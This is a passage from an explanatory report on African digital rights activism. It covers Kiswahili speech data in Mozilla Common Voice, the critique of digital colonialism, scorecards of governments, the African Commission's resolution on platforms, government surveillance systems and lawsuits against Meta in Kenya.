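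The Stanford money does not seem to have set the project's direction, since Nyabola had wanted to do something like it for years, but it did leave the project dependent on outside funds. There was no money for the workshops planned in Tanzania, and the Canadian High Commission helped pay for the Kenyan ones. Nyabola would like more public funding for African technology, so that developers can build what Africans want rather than what foreign investors will pay for. She and Njogu also told Quartz that technology companies should take the lead in funding language institutions. That would make the people who choose the words for surveillance reliant on those companies, a problem Nothias also found in Facebook's dealings with civil society.

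### Who controls a language online

In March 2022 the Lab held an online discussion with Tierra Común, a network of mostly Latin American activists and scholars who oppose what they call data colonialism. Nothias chaired it and wrote the introduction to the resulting booklet, *Decolonizing Data*. The organisers published an edited transcript instead of a video because they hoped readers would slow down and think. They also published translations into Spanish and Kiswahili.

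Nyabola argued in the discussion that language is a social matter before it is a technical one. Kenyans had to go online to apply for a driving licence or passport, or to register for tax. None of those websites was in Kiswahili, although translating them required no advance in computing. Only 12 per cent of Kenyans used a personal computer. The rest often had to travel to a cybercafe and pay an attendant to fill in the form, which she called a tax on poor people.

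Kathleen Siminyu, a Kenyan AI researcher then at the Mozilla Foundation, was working to expand the Kiswahili collection in Mozilla's Common Voice project, which asks volunteers to read sentences aloud and gives the recordings away so that anyone can train speech recognition on them. The collection had 655 hours at the time, and Siminyu hoped to reach between 1,000 and 2,000 within a year. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) puts the total in March 2026 at 1,064 hours from 1,518 speakers. Volunteers had confirmed that the speech matched the text for only 392 of those hours.

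The Kiswahili collection has almost stopped growing. *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, from September 2025, listed 1,119 hours, more than a later release, even though it had about 5,000 fewer recordings. The apparent fall in hours probably comes from a change in how Mozilla estimates the recordings' length. Kinyarwanda has far fewer speakers than Kiswahili but has 2,384 hours, of which volunteers have confirmed 2,002, according to Mozilla Common Voice.

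Siminyu cared as much about who was speaking as about the number of hours recorded. Speech recognition tends to work worse for women and for people over 30, so her team had a plan for recruiting women and wanted more older speakers. The March 2026 figures suggest that the team succeeded in recruiting women but not older speakers. Women made 37 per cent of the recordings and men 34 per cent, with no gender stated for the rest. People in their twenties made half of the recordings, and only ten speakers gave their age as 50 or over.

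Dialect was harder still. Siminyu explained that Kiswahili has 23 known dialects, and that missionaries based the standard language on one of them, Kiunguja, without consulting the Swahili people. Schools then taught native speakers that their home speech was incorrect, and some dialects are now nearly extinct. Her team worked with linguists to collect smaller sets of speech in other dialects, partly to find out whether software trained on the standard language fails their speakers. In March 2026 only about 7 per cent of the recordings in the main collection carried a dialect label. Kimvita, a dialect of the Kenyan coast, had 15 recordings from two people, far too few for such a test.

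Kiswahili has also pushed other languages aside. In *Citizenship, language and digital rights*, Nyabola (2024) acknowledges its "history of domination over other language communities". German colonial administrators made it the common language of the territory they ruled in East Africa. Many Kenyans now prefer Sheng, a mixed urban language that schools discourage, and some people asked Nyabola why she had not used it. She had invited Sheng speakers to the workshops, and they steered the group towards words that young people would say.

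Nyabola defends starting with Kiswahili because about 140 million people speak it and because its grammar makes translation into related languages easier than translation from English. The second reason holds for Kikuyu but not for Somali, which belongs to a different language family. Somali was one of the two languages in which others had begun similar projects by the end of 2022. In the discussion, Nyabola said that people who want to preserve languages should begin with the one most likely to disappear, even if it has only four speakers. She wanted to reach as many people as possible, and Kiswahili was the sensible choice for that. Speech researchers have since given other Kenyan languages more attention. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) describes about 3,000 hours of recordings in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali.

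Sabelo Mhlambi, another former fellow of the Lab and founder of the African-language AI company Bhala, was more suspicious of the enterprise. He compared today's technology companies to the missionaries who gave southern African languages a Latin alphabet in the 1800s. He said the missionaries wanted to print Bibles cheaply, and that the alphabet suits the languages so badly that an isiZulu sentence takes almost three times as long to read as an English one. Reading speed also depends on practice in each language, though, and many South Africans do most of their reading in English, which weakens the comparison.

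Mhlambi gave a better example from the present. Google translated the Zulu phrase *umuntu wabantu*, "a person of the people", as "a man of the people", although the original doesn't specify a man. Chimerah and colleagues cite the same kind of error as an example of algorithmic bias. Mhlambi proposed that Africans build their own tools, and he had made a phone keyboard with spelling correction and word prediction for African languages.

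Nothias then asked the panel whether campaigning for more languages online might also help companies collect data everywhere. Mhlambi thought it might. He called opening up languages to the world "pretty dangerous", since companies could use what they learned for surveillance and would keep most of the profit. Nick Couldry, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, would not rule out any technology in advance but wanted communities to have power over its design and use.

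Siminyu's answer was that communities should own their data and be able to refuse uses that might harm them. She described Māori speakers who had recorded their language to preserve it and who insisted that they owned the data when large companies became interested. Common Voice does not give Kiswahili speakers the power to refuse. Its licence forbids users to identify the speakers or republish the dataset but otherwise lets users do what they like, so a company building a tool to monitor Kiswahili phone calls can download the recordings on the same terms as a farmers' cooperative.

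## The critique of digital colonialism and the demands on platforms and AI, 2022 to 2026

The discussion of Kiswahili in March 2022 was part of a wider debate about digital colonialism, the claim that technology companies today play a role similar to that of colonial powers. In his introduction to the booklet by Magallanes Blanco and colleagues, Nothias wrote that the idea was "gaining traction" among scholars and activists, who used it to explain the harms of data-intensive technology and to imagine alternatives. The same year he wrote an essay on the subject for the Boston Review. According to the summary in Just Tech's *How to Fight Digital Colonialism*, Big Tech is extracting data and profit around the world, and activists in the Global South are showing what a fairer alternative might look like.

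In *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, Nothias (2025) notes that scholars in communication, law, computer science, anthropology and sociology all took up the idea of digital colonialism, or related ideas such as data colonialism and algorithmic colonization, at about the same time. He gives two reasons. The critique had historical precedents, and digital rights activists from the Global South had been developing and spreading it for a decade. He told NYU that these activists had "in many ways" inspired the scholars.

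The article also proposes a typology of digital colonialism with six core features. In the NYU interview, Nothias describes the resemblance to colonialism more loosely, as a "discourse of benevolence" among technology leaders combined with products that extract and exploit. Zuckerberg's defence of Free Basics in India, "Who could possibly be against this?", is a good example of that discourse. Extraction and exploitation are harder to show for Free Basics, because Facebook does not publish how many people use the service or what their data is worth.

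### Who had the idea first

Complaints of this kind are older than the web. Thomas McPhail's book *Electronic Colonialism* (1981) was about poorer countries' dependence on foreign media and communications equipment. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, the best-known theorists of the current wave of scholarship, published their article on data colonialism in 2018, and Michael Kwet published his on digital colonialism in 2019. According to The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the first has been cited more than 2,000 times and the second more than 1,000.

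Campaigners were using the phrase before either article appeared. In July 2017 Ellery Biddle, advocacy director of Global Voices, told the Guardian that Free Basics turned people into passive consumers of mostly Western corporate content, and called this digital colonialism. Biddle's comment supports Nothias's account of the order of events, although Biddle spoke for an international network rather than an African group.

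The early African evidence is thinner. Unwanted Witness in 2015 and Nyabola in 2016 objected to Free Basics mainly over net neutrality and surveillance. They noticed much of what theorists later called colonial, such as a foreign company deciding which websites poor people could open, but they did not develop a theory of it. Published texts may understate what African activists contributed, since activists do much of their thinking in workshops and on mailing lists.

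Some of the people involved were both activists and researchers, which makes it harder to tell who made the critique first. In 2022 Nyabola gave a keynote, "Decolonising the Internet", at a conference of internet researchers in Dublin with 565 participants. Her speech brought ideas from African activism directly into scholarship, but Couldry and Mejias's article had come out four years earlier.

African writers have since applied the idea to infrastructure. Mozilla Foundation's *New Research* presents a paper on undersea cables by Esther Mwema and Abeba Birhane, who see Google's Equiano cable and Meta's 2Africa cable as a new form of digital colonialism. The foundation exaggerates when it says these projects let the two companies own the infrastructure that carries up to 95 per cent of Africa's internet traffic. Undersea cables as a whole carry nearly all the traffic, but many belong to other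 companies, and Meta shares 2Africa with telephone companies including Orange and Vodafone. Mwema and Birhane also object that the companies present a commercial investment as altruism, the same objection Nothias made to Free Basics.

Objections to the colonial comparison have mostly concerned Couldry and Mejias rather than Nothias. Arun's (2025) review of their book *Data Grab*, *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, begins with a painting in the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam of a Dutch sugar factory in Java. An obvious difficulty with the comparison is that the Dutch forced Javanese villagers to grow sugar cane, whereas nobody forces a Zambian to open Facebook. The nearest thing to compulsion in the Kenyan debate was the Huduma Namba, a government scheme.

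Couldry and Mejias reply that colonialism was above all a vast seizure of resources, and that industrial capitalism grew out of it. They argue that companies now seize data in a similar way, from Americans and Chinese as well as Africans. This partly answers the objection about force, but it makes the theory less useful for explaining what is particular about Africa.

García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo (2026) would keep the term only for work that treats today's technology as a continuation of historical colonialism. They propose "data extractivism" for writers who use the term as a metaphor. Nothias's history does not depend on whether they are right, because activists could have spread an imprecise idea before scholars did.

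### What Nothias wants, and what he has said about AI

His own demands are modest for a critic of colonialism. He points out that authorities publish figures for newspaper circulation and television audiences, and he wants similar institutions for digital products, so that researchers and activists can find out where a product operates and how it affects people. He spent months tracking Free Basics with a VPN, which is a good argument for such institutions. The difficult part is making an American company answer an African researcher, and he does not name a body that could do this.

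He also wants scholars to work with activists and the people technology affects. He has invited content moderators and former delivery drivers to speak to his students, and in January 2025 he held a Wikipedia-editing event with Wikimedia Rwanda and students from NYU Abu Dhabi.

His third demand is that people stop confusing "free of charge" with "free". He told NYU that companies were aggressively promoting "free" generative AI tools and fighting anti-monopoly cases by pointing out that their products cost nothing. He called his work on zero-rating a cautionary tale for both, and gave the example of Free Basics users who were charged for supposedly free data. The parallel is not close, since technical faults caused those charges. The Indian campaigners' complaint about Facebook's head start fits AI better, because a company that can afford to give its product away may win users before smaller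 rivals have a chance.

Nothias has also written about AI and freedom of assembly. The Digital Civil Society Lab planned a book on this with a seed grant from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The Lab's *AI, Assembly and Democracy* explains that research on the internet and democracy had concentrated on speech and neglected how people find one another and gather. Police can use facial recognition on a crowd or locate nearby phones with a "stingray", a device that imitates a phone mast.

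*AI and Assembly*, a collection edited by Nothias and Bernholz and published in July 2025, argues that AI threatens assembly by grouping people without their consent, amplifying social biases and strengthening authoritarian surveillance. It also describes people organising in response, including London rideshare drivers campaigning for fair pay and East African activists calling for the protection of biometric data.

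Nothias wrote the introduction with Bernholz and co-wrote one of the six other chapters, *From Threat to Advocacy* (Garbe, Mwesigwa and Nothias, 2025). This 40-page chapter is probably the one about the East African activists. If so, his most substantial work on AI in Africa is about governments collecting fingerprints and facial data rather than about chatbots.

He and Bernholz also discussed what the book means for nonprofits at a conference in May 2025, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *What's Next for Digital Civil Society?* (2025). His body of work on AI is small compared with his years of research on Free Basics, and he has not set out a programme for regulating AI in Africa. African organisations have gone further, with demands of their own.

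### Scoring governments

Paradigm Initiative, which Sesan runs, publishes an annual report on digital rights called LONDA. The 2025 edition covers 29 African countries. Its researchers score each government out of 60 on 12 indicators, including internet shutdowns, data protection and laws against false news. They take their standards from a declaration by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body.

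According to Global Voices' *The signal we cannot ignore* (2026), Botswana's score rose from 28 to 35 after it put laws on data protection and access to information into effect. Nigeria fell from 36 to 35 and Sudan from 21 to 20. Egypt rose from 32 to 38, the same score as Senegal, after it published a new AI strategy and an open data policy. Egyptian law still allows indefinite surveillance without clear safeguards, so a government can apparently score well on this index with good policy documents.

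Campaigners can use LONDA's scores to hold a government to account from one year to the next, but LONDA does not score companies. According to the report, Kenya, Zimbabwe and Zambia were developing national AI strategies in 2025.

### Rules for platforms

The main regional demand on companies is Resolution 630, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Resolution on developing Guidelines to assist States monitor technology companies* (2025). It concerns the companies' duty to maintain "information integrity" through independent fact-checking. The commission adopted it on 11 March 2025, two months after Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Patricia Ainembabazi of CIPESA, the Ugandan digital rights organisation, welcomed the resolution and explained that the commission's special rapporteur on freedom of expression would write the guidelines,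 for use by civil society and regulators as well as states.

African groups have a practical reason for working at this level. A campaigner told APC that once a body such as the African Union takes a position, "it becomes easier to demand implementation in our countries". CIPESA's *Consultations Launched for African Guidelines on Ensuring Information Integrity on Tech Platforms* (2025) reported that UNESCO and the South African group Media Monitoring Africa opened regional consultations on the guidelines in 2025. Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation lists the measure, under the title *Resolution on developing Guidelines to assist States monitor technology companies*, as under deliberation. So far the resolution has led to consultations, and it places no obligation on Meta that a court could enforce.

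The resolution also carries a risk, because it would help governments monitor platforms, and some of those governments already abuse laws against false news. Global Voices reports that the authorities in Benin used the country's Digital Code to arrest newspaper editors and online activists who had criticised them. The requirement that fact-checking be independent is therefore the most important part of the resolution. Independence from companies matters too, since Meta has paid African fact-checkers for work on its platforms.

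CIPESA's #BeSafeByDesign campaign addresses its demands directly to platforms. According to CIPESA, the campaign began at a meeting of human rights defenders and activists in Nairobi, as part of a project that has run since December 2025 with funding from the Irene M. Staehelin Foundation. *Rethinking Platform Design and Accountability to Combat TFGBV in Africa* (Aparo, 2026) describes a webinar that CIPESA held for International Women's Day. TFGBV is technology-facilitated gender-based violence, which includes online harassment and deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos that AI can produce).

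As its name suggests, the campaign treats abuse as partly a problem of product design, which moderators cannot solve by deleting posts afterwards. This goes further than Owono's 2021 call for more moderators. CIPESA reports meetings and webinars but no changes by platforms in response.

### Cameras, identity cards and number plates

Much of the African work on AI concerns systems that governments buy. CIPESA's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* presents research by the African Digital Rights Network and the Institute of Development Studies, which found that at least 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance systems with AI-powered cameras and facial recognition. Governments say the systems reduce crime. The researchers found no independent evidence that they do, but did find governments using the systems to track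 protesters.

The theory of digital colonialism only partly fits these purchases, because foreign companies profit from them but an African government chooses the system and uses it on its own citizens. The companies and the government can then both refuse to explain the system. Thobekile Matimbe of Paradigm Initiative said suppliers had told the organisation's researchers that they had no responsibility to disclose details to civil society, according to Biometric Update's *Africa’s digital ID ecosystem needs more transparency to protect human rights*. Matimbe wants the public to know what personal data digital identity systems collect, where it goes and how long it stays there.

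Biometric identity cards can also exclude people. allAfrica's *Millions of Africans Locked Out of Services* (2025) reports the African Digital Rights Network's finding that millions of people cannot vote or get health care, schooling or social payments because these now require biometric enrolment.

CIPESA applied such scrutiny to Uganda's digital number plates. It told Parliament that nobody had published an assessment of the project's effect on data protection, and that official descriptions of the SIM chips, GPS trackers and Bluetooth beacons involved were inconsistent. A government that can track every car can find out who drove to a rally, and CIPESA argued that this could deter people from assembling, which is very close to the argument of *AI and Assembly*. It asked Parliament to require full disclosure.

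Eastleigh Voice reported in *Rights experts sound alarm on AI’s potential to target activists* that KICTANet similarly warned more than 200 Kenyan human rights defenders that the authorities could use facial recognition to identify and suppress them. CIPESA has documented people withdrawing from protest and public debate in 14 countries that built surveillance systems without safeguards, according to Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). The effect of the cameras is hard to separate from that of ordinary arrests, since the two usually occur together.

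### Meta in the Kenyan courts

The most direct pressure on Meta has come from lawsuits in Kenya. Daniel Motaung, a South African, had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the contractor Sama. In May 2022 he sued Meta and Sama over working conditions and the suppression of a union. More than 180 other moderators sued in March 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company, and the Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024.

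Another case concerns the war in northern Ethiopia. Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was murdered in 2021 after Facebook posts identified and threatened him. Meareg sued Meta in December 2022, together with Amnesty International researcher Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional law group. They want Meta to stop promoting hateful posts, employ more moderators for the region and create a compensation fund of about $1.6 billion. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case.

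These rulings decided only that Meta must answer the claims in Kenya, but that is more than any African group obtained over Free Basics. Most of the plaintiffs were workers and victims of violence, rather than the established digital rights organisations that Nothias studied.

Legal action may become easier. CIPESA's *African Lawyers Must Move From Using AI to Shaping its Governance* describes a course in Cairo on how lawyers can respond when algorithms contribute to discrimination or unlawful surveillance. CIPESA also planned a session on litigation for its annual forum in Mauritius in September 2026.

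### Do governments still take up most of the effort?

In 2019 Nothias argued that African groups had been too busy with state repression to campaign against Free Basics. The repression has continued. Cameroon cut off electronic communications from 23 October to 7 November 2025, around the delayed announcement of its presidential election results. Tanzania imposed a total blackout during its election that October and arrested more than 1,700 people. Early in 2026 Zambia forced RightsCon, the largest international conference on digital rights, to postpone less than a week before it was due to open. Global Voices regards the postponement as effectively a cancellation.

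Civil society groups have had some success against internet shutdowns. Kenyan courts have stopped some shutdowns and slowed the introduction of biometric systems, according to The Standard's *East Africa's digital rights reckoning demands more than infrastructure*. A West African regional court ruled against Senegal over its 2023 shutdowns, and the country had none in 2025. Global Voices credits the ruling, but Senegal had also elected a government in 2024 led by the opposition that the shutdowns had targeted.

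Data protection law has changed more than the behaviour of governments. Kenya passed a data protection law in 2019 and the Gambia passed one in November 2025. Nigeria now has a commission that actively enforces its law. Nigeria's consumer protection agency also fined Meta $220 million in 2024, largely over its handling of users' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. Enforcement is uneven elsewhere, as CIPESA's *Towards Regulation of App-Based Health Data in Africa* says of health apps. But campaigners in several countries now have a regulator to complain to, which they did not have when Free Basics arrived.

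State repression therefore no longer seems to divert civil society from pressing companies in the way Nothias described. CIPESA, for example, campaigns on both platform design and government surveillance. Most advocacy still appears to target governments, though, and officials now criticise Big Tech too. At a roundtable in February 2026, which Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) summarises, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, warned that AI could take African data, create dependency and perpetuate "digital neocolonialism". Kenya had experienced internet throttling during unrest the previous June.

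A lack of money may now limit the groups more than a lack of attention does. Funders were cutting support for internet freedom at a historic rate, and groups were having to narrow their work. The head of MISA, a media freedom organisation in southern Africa, warned that even its remaining support was at risk, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Civil Society Is Fighting to Protect Digital Rights Amid Global Crisis*. Some governments also restrict the foreign funding that many groups rely on. Ainembabazi, in *CIPESA Backs Call for African Court Advisory Opinion on Restrictive NGO Laws*, reports that CIPESA supports a request for the African Court's opinion on such laws.
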